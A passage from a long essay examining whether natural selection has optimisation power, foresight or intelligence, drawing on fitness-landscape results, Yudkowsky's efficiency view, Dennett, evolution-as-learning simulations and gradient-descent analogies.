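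A landscape can be difficult even if a path of improvements exists. In 2019, Artem Kaznatcheev described families of landscapes in which the number of steps some uphill paths take to reach any peak grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the number of steps doubled with each added variable, such a path would take about 10¹⁵ steps with 50 variables. Jeavons, Kaznatcheev and David Cohen later showed that some simple kinds of fitness function rule out such long paths. Jeavons says nobody yet knows how common the hard landscapes are.

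These results are good evidence that variation and selection can't solve every problem, but weaker evidence that someone must have tuned biological evolution. A programmer usually wants to solve one particular problem by a deadline, and has to adjust the program when it fails. Evolution doesn't have to produce any particular result. If wheels are hard to reach by small improvements, animals can evolve legs instead, and biologists will study legs because those are what evolved. Jeavons grants that it may be misleading to think of evolution as solving a problem.

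Organisms make up much of the environment, so it is also hard to treat the environment as a separate supplier of information. Culberson imagines a plant with one huge leaf lying flat on the ground. It would collect sunlight with very little waste, whereas a tree has to build a trunk and shades many of its own leaves. But trees also shade the flat leaf, so they outcompete it. In this example, earlier evolution produced the conditions that favour a trunk, so those conditions cannot be a source of power wholly independent of the process.

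### Invention before selection

On the supply of variants, one participant in an online discussion argued that even a one-in-a-billion chance of inventing agriculture or flight is tremendous optimisation power. In the participant's view, selection may later leave only the groups that succeeded, but that does not mean selection did the optimising. They added that nobody could force cats to invent general relativity, whereas human minds can invent it, though rarely.

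Another participant replied that a mere possibility isn't optimisation, because nothing counts as success without a criterion. This participant was fairly sure that enough time, resources and cats would produce general relativity after all. The point was that variation and selection, if continued long enough, can make many things possible that are impossible now.

Suppose, for illustration, that random behaviour would produce agriculture once in 10³⁰ attempts and human groups produce it once in 10⁹. Dembski and Marks's formula then gives human inventiveness log₂(10²¹), or about 70 bits. If a billion or more groups try, and selection preserves those that succeed, selection adds up to 30 bits. Most of the power was therefore present before selection acted if the baseline is random behaviour, but only selection's 30 bits count if the baseline is what people ordinarily do. The two participants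 were partly disagreeing about which baseline to use.

The first participant is right that a one-in-a-billion chance can be a great achievement. But the example of the cats supports the second participant, because the cats' descendants would need different brains to do physics, and a long period of cumulative selection might produce such brains. Human inventiveness also evolved, so a supply of variants that looks like an outside source of power over a thousand years may be a product of selection over a hundred million years.

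### Power relative to a class of environments

The landscape cannot be the whole source of the power either, because different methods get very different results on the same landscape. Mutation and selection quickly reach the best 20-site genotype by following the smooth slope, which random draws don't use.

Wolpert and Macready express this geometrically. They represent a search method by one list of numbers and the probabilities of the various problems by another. Performance is the inner product of the two lists, which one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the example with four designs, if a share s of the landscapes are smooth and those of each kind are equally likely, the climber finds

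1.25s + 0.75(1 − s) = 0.75 + 0.5s

fit designs on average. It beats random testing if s is more than one half and loses to it if s is less. Neither the climber's rule nor the value of s determines the result alone.

The objections do not refute the claim that the optimisation power of a step or of a whole process is relative to a class of environments and a way of producing variants. A figure for the power of natural selection in general therefore has no definite meaning. Eyes and wings are evidence that evolution on Earth has often met fitness landscapes it could climb but, as Culberson warns, not that the same procedure would efficiently solve problems of every kind.

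## The view that evolution is powerful but not intelligent

Many people accept that evolution on Earth has had great optimisation power but deny that it is intelligent. *Natural selection according to Darwin* points out that in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin habitually wrote as if natural selection were an intelligent agent, which could "pick out with unerring skill each improvement". Biologists now treat such phrases as metaphors, but people give different reasons for not taking them literally. Some say that the steps are blind, some that evolution is slow and wasteful, and some that nothing in it represents the future.

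### Blind steps in a chain

The simplest argument is that no mutation, birth or death involves foresight, so the whole process doesn't either. As it stands, this is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. People understand English even though none of their neurons does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) makes the same point about life in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*. Living things are made of parts that are not alive and comprehend nothing, such as the proteins that move cargo around a cell or correct its DNA. He asks why comprehension should be the one ability that uncomprehending parts can't produce together.

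A chain of blind steps can have foresight, even if each step only starts from the result of the one before. A chess program is such a chain. Each of its instructions does something trivial, such as adding two numbers, and starts from whatever the previous instruction left in the computer's memory. No instruction takes account of what will happen four moves later, but the program can still reject a capture because it would lose the queen by then. Evolution is also a chain of steps, whereas neurons interact all the time, but this difference doesn't rule out foresight in evolution.

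Before the program moves, its memory contains a description of the position that would follow the capture and a score for that position. The score affects which move it makes. One can therefore repair the argument by adding the premise that a process takes account of a later outcome only if something in it represents that outcome beforehand and affects the present step, and that nothing in evolution does this. In Elster's example of the three proteins, form B spreads and puts the better form C out of reach because nothing in the population represents C.

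The added premise is about how evolution is organised, so it needs evidence. Some researchers dispute it because they think past selection can make useful variants more likely in future. Even if the premise is true, it shows only that evolution lacks foresight. To conclude that evolution is not intelligent, one must also assume that intelligence requires foresight, and some definitions of intelligence do not require it.

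### What a useful mutation costs

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Deep Blue could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, whereas a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky says natural selection also works across many domains, so only efficiency separates it from human engineering. Engineers work faster and need less computation. He suspects this is because people can reason abstractly about whole groups of designs, but this hypothesis is not part of his definition.

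Yudkowsky may credit evolution with too much breadth. Natural selection produced hives, dams and venom, but in separate lineages. His own *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) points out that foxes and lions gain nothing when snakes evolve a better venom. Some bacteria acquire genes from other species, but beavers can't copy the honeycomb from bees. If we assess each lineage separately, evolution does worse than engineers on breadth too.

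The 2007 essay also calculates how slowly a useful mutation spreads. Suppose that carriers of a mutation have on average 1.03 times as many children as other organisms, an advantage s of 0.03, which is large for a mutation. Its chance of spreading to the whole population is about

2s = 2 × 0.03 = 0.06,

or 6%. This is an approximation to the longer formula that Razeto-Barry and Frick use, which gives 5.8% in a large population. About 94 times out of 100, then, the mutation disappears by bad luck while it is still rare.

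If it does spread, the number of generations it needs in a population of N organisms is about

2 ln(N)/s.

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 3% per generation. In a population of 100,000, it starts at about 1 to 100,000 and reaches about 100,000 to 1 when only one non-carrier remains. It must therefore grow by a factor of 100,000 twice. Each increase takes about ln(100,000)/0.03 = 11.51/0.03, or 384 generations, for a total of 768. Population size makes little difference, since a population five times as large raises the total only to 875. The size of the advantage matters much more. A mutation with a 1% advantage would need 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million, which is Yudkowsky's figure for the number of people in hunter-gatherer times.

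Waiting for the mutation can take even longer. If each generation miscopies one DNA base in a hundred million, a particular error appears about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If it has a 6% chance of spreading each time, it will appear about 17 times on average before it spreads, which takes roughly 1,700 generations.

The delays add up when one mutation depends on another. Suppose mutation B gives an advantage of 5%, but only to organisms that already have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once the whole population has A, that chance rises to 10%. Neander saw this kind of dependence as a reason to call selection creative. Yudkowsky uses it to show that selection is slow, because A usually has to finish spreading before B can start. A human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred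 interdependent parts in an afternoon.

These calculations describe a single mutation well, but they are a poor measure of evolution as a whole. One commenter objected that the same approach to a nervous system would measure only the abilities of a dendrite, one of the branches through which a nerve cell receives signals. The objection is partly right, because many unrelated mutations can spread through a sexually reproducing population at once. The 768 generations are therefore the time one improvement takes to spread, not the interval between improvements. The objection is weaker against the example of A and B, which is about how mutations combine.

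Yudkowsky compares evolution with human intelligence but has a figure only for evolution. He says nobody has a good way to calculate how efficient human intelligence is, so he relies on examples. He recalls the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years. But he acknowledges that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

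Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. A run of 768 generations takes about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation, but 16 days for bacteria that divide every half hour. Another commenter argued that waiting hundreds of rounds for a 3% improvement might be worthwhile if each round took little computing time. A faster computer would save time without changing how selection works, so it would be odd to call selection more intelligent as a result. Counting trials avoids this problem, because 768 generations of 100,000 organisms are about 77 million lives at any speed.

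Even if intelligence is measured by efficiency, an inefficient process still has a little intelligence. Yudkowsky's definition therefore supports the claim that evolution is much less intelligent than an engineer. The claim that evolution has no intelligence at all would require a minimum efficiency, and he doesn't give one.

### Keeping what worked and predicting what will work

The argument from models makes a sharper distinction, which the researcher Raymond Douglas describes in his May 2026 forum essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*. Something can become very good at achieving an outcome because predictions about how to achieve it guide its behaviour, or because selection has preserved behaviour that achieved it in the past. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection, because the drug kills those that lack resistance. A hacker relies on prediction, getting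 into a secure system by working out how its defences will respond.

*Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* explains that an outer process such as evolution selects on the actual consequences of particular histories, rather than modelling the expected consequences of many possible histories and searching among them. Failures therefore have to happen before evolution can select against them. An engineer can reject a weak beam after a calculation, but if bridges improved only by selection, some would have to fall down first.

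Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the kind of ability that selection can produce without any prediction. He compares the food sieve of a caddis fly larva with a lobster trap. Both collect food from water, and they have their shapes for similar reasons. The makers of lobster traps understood most of those reasons and explained them to one another. Dennett says the reasons for the sieve's shape are not represented anywhere, either in the insect's brain or in the process of natural selection. He thinks people usually get the relation between competence and comprehension backwards. In a talk published by Big Think, he describes comprehension as an effect of many competences, not their source.

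*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that Dennett denies foresight to nature while granting it to human designers. In a later book, Dennett contrasts Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, which Gaudí planned, with a similar-looking termite colony that has no designer. But Dennett also says that a brain resembles a termite colony, which makes Gaudí's foresight puzzling. It is much less puzzling if foresight depends on representing a result beforehand. Gaudí had drawings and models of the basilica before the builders finished it, although no neuron in his brain could have understood them. Termites apparently build their mounds without any representation of the finished mound.

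### What happens when conditions change

Douglas says that predictive optimisers can adapt their behaviour to new situations, as far as their model of the world allows, whereas the products of selection often fail outside the conditions that shaped them. Taste buds are a standard example. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* explains that 50,000 years ago they directed people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and important. They still do so where calories are plentiful and eating too many is harmful. *Adaptation Executors* says that if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. A dietitian, by contrast, could change the menu on the day they learned that people were eating this way.

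Selection also produces behaviour that achieves something without anyone intending it. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to know this, so we would expect it to keep pushing even if an experimenter gave it unlimited food. Douglas adds that people may underestimate how much searching went into a product of selection, because they can't see anything calculating. He recommends estimating how much searching went into a tradition that nobody can justify before abandoning it.

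The distinction needs tightening because Douglas, in a footnote, counts a thing as predictive if it either makes predictions or was made by a predictor. By that rule a lobster trap is predictive, although it will work no better than a taste bud if lobsters change their habits. The prediction about new conditions applies only to things that contain their own model. Even those can fail, since according to *Selection vs Control*, a controller that searches for plans in a model of the world can do only as well as the model allows, and its success depends on the real consequences.

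The taste buds are also evidence about a product of evolution, not about evolution itself. Populations do adapt to new conditions, as resistant bacteria show, but usually after many individuals have died. To test evolution for foresight, one has to ask whether it can respond to a change in advance. Suppose a region will become dry in ten years. A plant breeder who reads the forecast can start selecting drought-resistant wheat now. Among wild grasses, drought resistance will start to spread only when dry weather gives the resistant plants an advantage, unless it is already useful for another reason. This difference is better evidence that evolution lacks foresight than the failures of taste buds are.

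### Between selection and prediction

Douglas lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, but a commenter doubted that it belonged there. In the other examples, some variants in a population disappear, whereas gradient descent has no pool of candidates to accept or reject. Another commenter replied that gradient descent and natural selection are roughly the same. Both make local changes with little or no foresight, and one can think of gradient descent as using the slope of the loss to choose among all possible small steps.

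Gradient descent doesn't fit the predictive class well either, but it does involve a small prediction. When the square-root program is at 1, its loss is 1 and the slope is −4. Based on that slope, moving the estimate up by 0.2 should reduce the loss by 0.8, to 0.2. The actual loss at 1.2 is about 0.31. The program uses this rough prediction to make the change without first trying others, but the prediction covers only one small step. Natural selection can also move a population's average along the slope of fitness, as Frank's equation shows, but only through differences in how many offspring organisms actually have.

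Other systems both predict and select. A chess program predicts by trying out many moves in a model and selecting among them, so one commenter asked whether prediction is just selection carried out internally. Another suggested that a predictive optimiser can have selective parts, and that its defining feature is beliefs about the outside world. That seems right, and it explains why prediction is often more efficient. Testing a bad move in the program's model takes only a little computing time, whereas a bad mutation may kill the organism that carries it.

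Selection can also produce predictors, such as animals with brains, which predict some consequences of their actions. One commenter guessed that this happens when conditions vary so much that it is easier to evolve an animal that can predict them than one with a fixed response to each. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes two levels in such arrangements. A slow outer process learns inefficiently but from real results, such as death or bankruptcy, and it trains and constrains a faster inner process that may be mistaken. If evolution includes its organisms, then parts of it have been predictive for a long time. But an animal that predicts where it will find food is not predicting what its lineage will become, so its foresight doesn't make evolution as a whole foresighted, although it may affect which animals survive.

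### Degrees of foresight

Because of these mixed cases, it may be more useful to ask how much foresight a process has than whether it has any. In *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, Arne Dietrich (2025) proposes a continuum of "sightedness", based on how closely the production of new variants correlates with the standards they will have to meet. At the blind end, where he places biological evolution, there is no correlation. At the other end, every change is an improvement. Dietrich compares the blind end to the first climber on a new route, who has to find the way by trial and error, and the other end to the second climber, who has a rope from above.

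Human creativity lies in between because it is only partly blind. In studies that compare experts with beginners, the experts' knowledge of a problem informs their new ideas, but they still have to guess. Elsewhere, Douglas describes cultural selection as a middle case. He says that for much of history, people didn't know why their ways of preparing food worked, and most of the improvement came from selection rather than prediction.

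Dietrich's continuum is about the direction of new variants, which is different from how far ahead a process can predict. Gradient descent would come close to the sighted end because the slope directs each change, yet it takes no account of anything beyond the next step. A dog breeder relies on random mutations but can choose parents with a plan for puppies several generations away. A single scale would hide this difference, so it is better to ask separately how well directed the variants are and how far ahead the process can predict.

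Experiments could test both questions. For the first, a biologist could compare how often new variants are helpful with how often random changes would be. For the second, the biologist could signal a coming change in conditions and see whether the response begins before the change does. A yes or no answer would leave out most of what such experiments could find.

Even if foresight comes in degrees, evolution may have none. If mutations arise without regard to their usefulness and only present reproduction determines which ones spread, evolution has no foresight in either respect, however impressive its products are. Dennett warns that as a system's competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it has no comprehension at all. He is writing about devices and minds, whose growing competence comes from changes in how they work. Natural selection can produce better eyes and wings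 by repeating the same blind steps for long enough, so they are not evidence that it has changed in a similar way. Evidence of such a change would have to come from how lineages produce new variants.

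## The view that a sequence of blind steps can learn to anticipate

The way a lineage produces new variants can itself evolve. Richard Watson, a computer scientist, and Eörs Szathmáry, a biologist, think this could give evolution some ability to anticipate. Their 2016 paper, *How Can Evolution Learn?*, combines evolutionary theory, which explains how random variation and selection lead to gradual adaptation, with learning theory. Learning theory explains how a system that adjusts gradually can use knowledge from past experience to direct its later behaviour towards good outcomes. If selection is one form of gradual adjustment, evolution may be able to learn too. Watson and Szathmáry hope this will help to explain evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation.

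Watson states the conclusion more boldly in the University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), where he says natural selection is "sufficient to produce significant features of intelligent problem-solving". On this view, a series of steps can prepare a lineage for conditions it has not yet met, even if each step is myopic.

### Present errors and unseen cases

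A learning program can do well on new cases even though each of its steps responds only to its training examples. Suppose a program predicts a number y from a number x with the formula y = wx, and has two training examples, x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 4. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it equals 2.5(w − 2)², with a slope of 5(w − 2). Starting from w = 0 with a step length of 0.1, gradient descent takes w to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, halving the distance to 2 each time. After ten steps w is 1.998, so the program predicts 19.98 for x = 10, although none of the steps used any information about that case.

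The prediction for x = 10 is right only if y is still twice x there. The program can make this prediction only because one number, w, determines all its answers. A program that stored a separate answer for every x could learn both examples perfectly and still have no answer for 10.

In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) compare this limited kind of learning to a bed of clay, which loses the imprint of one object when another is pressed into it. They think selection has the same limitation if each gene controls only one trait. To generalise, a lineage needs something that links its traits, as w links the program's answers.

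### Selection on the connections between genes

Genes affect one another's activity during development, and these connections can mutate. Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, gives the example of an animal's legs. Mutations can make a leg longer, but they can also change whether the forelimbs and hindlimbs vary together. If they vary separately, an animal with longer forelimbs alone may be worse off, so a lineage that would benefit from being taller may have no way to get there through mutations that are each an improvement. If they vary together, one mutation can make the whole animal taller. The connection changes which designs are one mutation apart, and so changes the fitness landscape.

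Real development coordinates changes in this way. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes an experiment in which a change to the genetic pathway for eye development gave fruit flies fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. In the limbs of four-legged animals, bone and skin precursors come first and other tissues form around them in response to their signals, so the skeleton can change without a matching mutation in every other tissue. These cases are good evidence that gene regulation affects which variants arise, but they don't show that past selection shaped that regulation to suit new environments.

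A simplified model shows how selection could do that. Each trait is either +1 or −1, and b is the strength of the connection between two traits. A positive b pushes them towards the same state, and a negative b towards opposite states. If the present environment favours the states s₁ and s₂, a small mutation that moves b in the direction of the product s₁s₂ brings the adult closer to the favoured form, so it tends to spread. If the environment alternates, these changes add up when the favoured states always match, and cancel when they match only half the time. The connection therefore comes to reflect what the environments had in common, although each change spread because it suited the environment at the time.

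Neural networks can learn by a similar rule, called Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. Watson says that gene networks evolve the way neural networks learn.

### Three environments out of eight

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested this idea in a computer simulation. Their organisms resembled insects with four parts: antennae, forewings, hindwings and a tail. Each part had four elements, which could combine in 16 ways, but only two combinations were ever useful, such as a complete pair of wings or none. Choosing one useful combination for each part gives 16 bodies. The researchers set aside half as exact opposites of the others, which left a family of eight.

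Each genotype contained a list of numbers, G, for the starting state of the embryo, and a table of connections, B, through which the traits influenced one another as the embryo grew. If P is the adult, S the body that the current environment favours and N the number of traits, then the fitness was

½(1 + P·S/N) − λc.

The product P·S adds up how well the traits match. The penalty for connections is c, and λ sets its weight. The computer made small random changes to G and B and kept them only if they raised fitness in the current environment. It changed B much more slowly than G. One genotype stood for the whole population, so lineages that evolved well could not outcompete those that evolved badly.

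The environment favoured three of the eight bodies in turn. Kouvaris and colleagues then grew 5,000 random embryos with the evolved connections held fixed and counted the adult bodies to find out what the connections had stored. Before evolution, every possible body had been equally likely.

Without a penalty on connections, the result depended on how quickly the environment changed. When it changed every two generations, development always produced the same body, which had the more common state of each part but matched none of the three targets. When it changed every 40,000 generations, development produced all three targets and, less often, three members of the family that selection had never favoured. When it changed every four million generations, development produced only the first target. Development did not produce all eight members of the family at any rate of change.

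Kouvaris and colleagues then changed the environment every 20,000 generations for 150 cycles, or nine million generations, and varied the other conditions. When each connection reduced fitness in proportion to its strength, the evolved development produced all eight bodies in the family, including five that had never been targets.

They also tested whether this helped later evolution. With the connections still fixed, they let G evolve towards each of the eight targets for up to 2,500 generations, and averaged 1,000 runs per target. Lineages that had evolved sparse connections under this cost adapted much faster than those that had evolved without any cost. The lineages from the other conditions could not reach one of the targets, because their development could no longer produce that body.

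### How the networks overfitted

When connections carried no fitness penalty, evolution at first made development better suited both to the three past environments and to the whole family of eight. Later, its fit to the three kept improving but its fit to the eight got worse. The same thing happens when a neural network starts to memorise its training examples, which machine learning researchers call overfitting. To illustrate the difference between memorising and generalising, Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, compares an animal that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake but no other snake with one that recognises snakes in general.

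The simplified model shows why three environments are too few. Two elements of the same part always have the same relation, so the average of s₁s₂ is 1 or −1. Forewings and tails are supposed to vary independently, but two parts can't match in exactly half of three targets. If they match in two and differ in the third, the average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Selection will strengthen a connection between them, although the correlation is an accident of which three targets came up.

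Suppose a penalty reduces every connection by 0.4. A connection of 1, which reflects a real regularity, falls to 0.6, and an accidental one of 1/3 disappears. A penalty on the square of a connection's strength takes the most from strong connections and little from weak ones. It might halve both, leaving 0.5 and about 0.17, so the accidental connection would survive. The full simulation was more complicated but showed the same contrast. The penalty on squared strength made unseen bodies more common but did not produce the whole family. Adding random noise to the targets had a similar benefit, but it only delayed overfitting. When the penalty was too high, the networks learned nothing.

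The comparison with learning is more than a metaphor, because Kouvaris and colleagues found that standard machine-learning remedies for overfitting had the expected effects on evolution. The match is not perfect. Erden and Faltings point out that a neural network trained on a new task usually loses its ability to do the old one. In the simulation with very slow changes, the lineage instead kept the first body and could not learn the later ones.

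### When selection takes a gradient step

The computer in this simulation never calculated a slope. Under certain conditions, though, a round of mutation and selection is on average a gradient step. Let a genome be a list of continuous numbers, θ. A parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one mutant, θ + m, and only one of the two survives. Tiny mutations are equally likely in every direction, with variance μ² along each axis. If F is fitness, the mutant's advantage is about ∇F·m, so it survives with a probability of about ½ + c∇F·m, where c measures the strength of selection. The average change in the genome is then

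E[m(½ + c∇F·m)] = cμ²∇F.

The ½ contributes nothing because m and −m are equally likely. What remains points straight up the slope of fitness.

Real evolution does not meet these conditions exactly. DNA is a sequence of discrete letters, and some mutations are more common than others, which can skew the average step away from the slope. Fitness often depends on what other organisms are doing, as with Glennan's water bugs, so the slope changes as the population does. The calculation also leaves out the mixing of genes between lineages. One can extend it to a population that mixes its genes thoroughly, but only by assuming that no new species form.

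Critics of the claim that natural selection is stochastic gradient descent are right that the two have different kinds of noise. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from using a random batch of examples for each step, and it vanishes wherever all the examples give the same slope. The noise in the calculation above comes from the random direction of mutations, so it would remain even if every organism lived in identical conditions. A finding about neural networks that depends on the noise from batches may therefore not apply to evolution.

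A more recent derivation comes closer to ordinary training. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, considers an asexual population whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve with mean φ and variance σ². After one generation the mean is

φ′ = φ + σ²∇log F(φ) + ξ.

The variance acts as the step length. If a lineage starts from one individual, mutation adds μ² to the variance in each generation, so selection moves the mean 25 times as far on a given slope after 25 generations as after one.

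The variance would eventually grow too large for the approximation. Grimmer prevents this by repeatedly choosing a random part of the population to follow, which adds the noise ξ. That noise is partly an artefact of the method, since running many such lineages and combining them according to their fitness recovers the full population. But F can also differ between generations, as when each generation of birds meets different predators. This variation does resemble training on random batches, because each generation experiences a sample of the possible environments.

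These derivations undermine the argument that selection can't learn because it follows only a local slope, since neural networks learn by doing the same. They don't show that evolution generalises, because a program with a separate answer for every x can follow gradients too.

### Learning during life

Grimmer extends the model to animals that learn. The genotype now determines how an animal's brain is set up at birth and how experience changes it. Each animal learns during its life, and selection over the generations changes how the animals learn. In machine learning, this two-level process is called meta-learning. Midler and Vazquez (2026) draw a similar contrast between treating evolution as a way to set a network's starting condition and using genetic algorithms in which selection does all the optimising.

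Suppose a young bird has to identify a long series of predators, and each mistake carries a 5% risk of death. A slow learner that would make 40 mistakes has a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, chance of surviving. A fast learner that would make 20 has a 36% chance. If the predators change every generation, a fixed ability to recognise one of them is of little use, but selection still strongly favours birds that learn quickly. In this model, a bird's success depends on its performance throughout childhood. Engineers had already used the same measure, total performance over a training run, to produce networks that learn new tasks quickly.

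Biologists call this sort of process the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan introduced it to computer scientists, and Grimmer describes their 1987 model as a cornerstone result. The organisms in the model had 20 possible brain connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ arrangements was useful. An almost correct arrangement was no more useful than any other wrong one, so selection alone could not favour arrangements that were closer to the correct one.

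Each gene in the model made a connection present or absent, or left it open for the organism to set by guessing. In the first population of 1,000, about half the genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter wrong. An organism could make up to 1,000 guesses in its life. The sooner it found the useful arrangement, the more likely it was to reproduce, up to 20 times as likely. Its offspring inherited its genes but not the settings it had guessed.

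Only an organism with no wrong genes could succeed, and the chance of having none was 0.75²⁰, or about three in 1,000. An organism with ten right genes and ten open ones had a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding with each guess, and a 62% chance over its lifetime. With eleven right genes and nine open ones, the lifetime chance was 86%. Guessing thus gave the fitness landscape a slope, and wrong genes soon almost disappeared from the population. Many genes stayed open, because an organism with few open connections could find the right settings for them within a few guesses.

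Hinton and Nowlan's model is strong evidence that learning can help selection reach an arrangement that it would otherwise find only by luck. It isn't evidence that selection looks ahead, because an organism that guessed the arrangement had more offspring in its own generation, and selection responded to that.

### Learning without selection

Watson and several colleagues have since argued that a physical system can learn without either selection or a designer. Buckley and colleagues call the process natural induction and demonstrate it with simulated weights joined by springs. The springs are slightly plastic. If r is a spring's present length and l is its natural length, then l slowly changes at a rate of

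dl/dt = (k/γ)(r − l),

where k is the stiffness of the spring and γ measures its resistance to permanent deformation. For example, a spring with a natural length of 10 that stays stretched to 12 slowly becomes a longer spring.

The springs pull against one another, so some remain strained when the weights come to rest. Occasional shocks scatter the weights, which may then settle into a different arrangement. Each time the weights settle, the springs deform slightly to fit that arrangement, which makes the network more likely to return to it. In a network of 15 weights whose springs had deformed in one resting position, more than 98% of random starts led back to that position.

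More surprisingly, after many shocks, a network of 300 weights settled into arrangements with less strain than any it had reached before, even when Buckley and colleagues measured the strain with the original springs. They attribute this to generalisation. The springs had stored relations between weights that many fairly good arrangements shared, and these relations also held in better arrangements that the network had not yet visited.

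Over ten runs, the median result was 3.4 standard deviations better than the original network's average. If the logarithms of the energies follow a normal distribution, only about one in 3,000 of the original resting positions would do at least as well. That is about 11.5 bits of optimisation power, measured against the original resting positions.

This may be the clearest example of myopic steps that improve future performance, because each spring responds only to its present strain and nothing reproduces. It is much weaker evidence about living things. Buckley and colleagues think many biological networks give way under stress and suffer occasional shocks, but they don't claim that the necessary conditions are common. Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, suggest that selection may sometimes act as a memory, preserving adaptations that arose through natural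 induction. To support this, biologists would have to find a useful trait that arose this way before selection spread it.

The proposal goes against the usual view. Futuyma (2017), in *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis*, writes that natural selection "remains the only known cause of increase in fitness". Low strain is not fitness, so the spring networks would be a counterexample only if the same process made an organism better at surviving or reproducing.

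### What the future must share with the past

All eight environments in the insect simulation favoured bodies made from the same parts. According to Kouvaris and colleagues, the successful networks reduced the possible bodies from 65,536 equally likely ones (16 bits) to 16 (4 bits). Each body made from these parts therefore became 4,096 times more likely, a gain of 12 bits by Dembski and Marks's formula. But if a new environment had favoured wings in one of their other 14 states, the lineage would have done better with its original connections.

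Past experience can't settle which regularities will last. Buckley and colleagues point out that two white swans are consistent both with the rule that all swans are white and with the rule that the first two are white and the rest pink. Any learner has to favour some rules over others, a preference known as an inductive bias. A penalty on connections favours the rule that parts vary independently, and Kouvaris and colleagues had chosen environments in which that was true. The no-free-lunch theorem describes this limit on learning. It applies to human learners too, so it is no reason to deny that evolution learns. But it means that how well evolution anticipates depends on how real environments change.

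Even in favourable environments, the anticipation is limited. Suppose a species of grass has lived through many droughts, and its development now allows a single mutation to produce a well-coordinated drought-resistant plant. The species will probably adapt faster to the next drought, but it won't start adapting early in response to a coming drought, as a plant breeder with a forecast could. Evolved development can therefore direct variation better without making selection respond earlier. Watson seems to accept this, since he says the intelligent part is the connections that let evolution solve new problems without "thinking ahead".

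### By-products and held-out tests

One could object that a lineage hasn't learned to anticipate anything if its readiness for new environments is a by-product. It was a by-product in the insect simulation, where sparse networks spread because connections reduced fitness, and their usefulness in the other five environments had no effect on selection.

The program that learned y = 2x was not trained on x = 10, so its correct answer there was also a by-product of fitting its training examples. Someone who accepts that the program learned can't reject the evolutionary case for this reason alone.

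Engineers tune a network's settings, but nobody does this for a wild species. Engineers usually keep some examples out of training, test the network on them and choose the settings that work best. Kouvaris and colleagues did something similar when they compared different fitness penalties for genetic connections and different levels of noise, and reported the best. Without such tuning, the penalty in a wild species might be too low to prevent overfitting or so high that it prevents learning. The best kind of penalty worked over a range of strengths, which helps, but biologists would have to measure whether real penalties fall within such a range. Competition between lineages might do some of the tuning if those with inflexible development died out more often, but the simulation did not include this.

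The objection is weaker against Grimmer's birds. Each generation faces new predators, so a bird that learns quickly is more likely to survive its own childhood. Selection therefore favours fast learning for its immediate benefit.

### What became clever

A critic can accept all these results and say that only the organisms became clever. In the insect simulation, the rule in the last generation was the same as in the first: make a small random change and keep it if fitness rises. Only the connections had changed, and they are part of the organism's development. *Evolutionary Connectionism* argues that a brain is clever because of how the relations between its neurons are organised, not because the neurons are clever, and that evolutionary innovation can likewise come from relations between parts. The critic could agree and add that those relations are inside the organism.

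People usually talk about machine learning this way, saying that a network has learned to recognise snakes, not that gradient descent has. By the same usage, the lineage learned and natural selection was only its training rule. Buckley and colleagues give selection even less credit, suggesting that when selection acts on the connections of a developmental network, it may be more correct to attribute the improved problem-solving to natural induction.

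The critic is right about the rule. But an organism's development also determines what later mutations will produce. Unlike the square-root program, whose code never changes, a lineage has low duality in Flint's sense, because the connections between genes are both a result of earlier steps and part of the machinery for later ones. If "the process" includes the organisms that vary and reproduce, the process did change.

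Kouvaris and colleagues replaced the embryos' starting states with random ones, and development still produced members of the family, so the information was in the connections. The connections had acquired it over millions of generations, each starting from the connections the previous one had left.

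## How many bits a step supplies and whether they add up

By Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, the contributions of the steps in the insect simulation, or in any other chain of steps, always add up to the total. But this settles less than it seems to about whether optimisation power belongs to the whole process or only to its steps.

Let qₜ be the fraction of possible states that rank at least as high as the state after step t. The optimisation power at that point is −log₂ qₜ, so step t adds log₂(qₜ₋₁/qₜ) bits. When one adds up the gains of n steps, all the intermediate fractions cancel:

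log₂(q₀/q₁) + log₂(q₁/q₂) + … + log₂(qₙ₋₁/qₙ) = log₂(q₀/qₙ).

A step that makes things worse has a negative gain, and the equation still holds. It holds for any series of states, even one copied out of a book, so it isn't evidence that a process accumulates anything. Similarly, the total climb minus the total descent on a path from a valley to a summit equals the difference in height, no matter who walks it.

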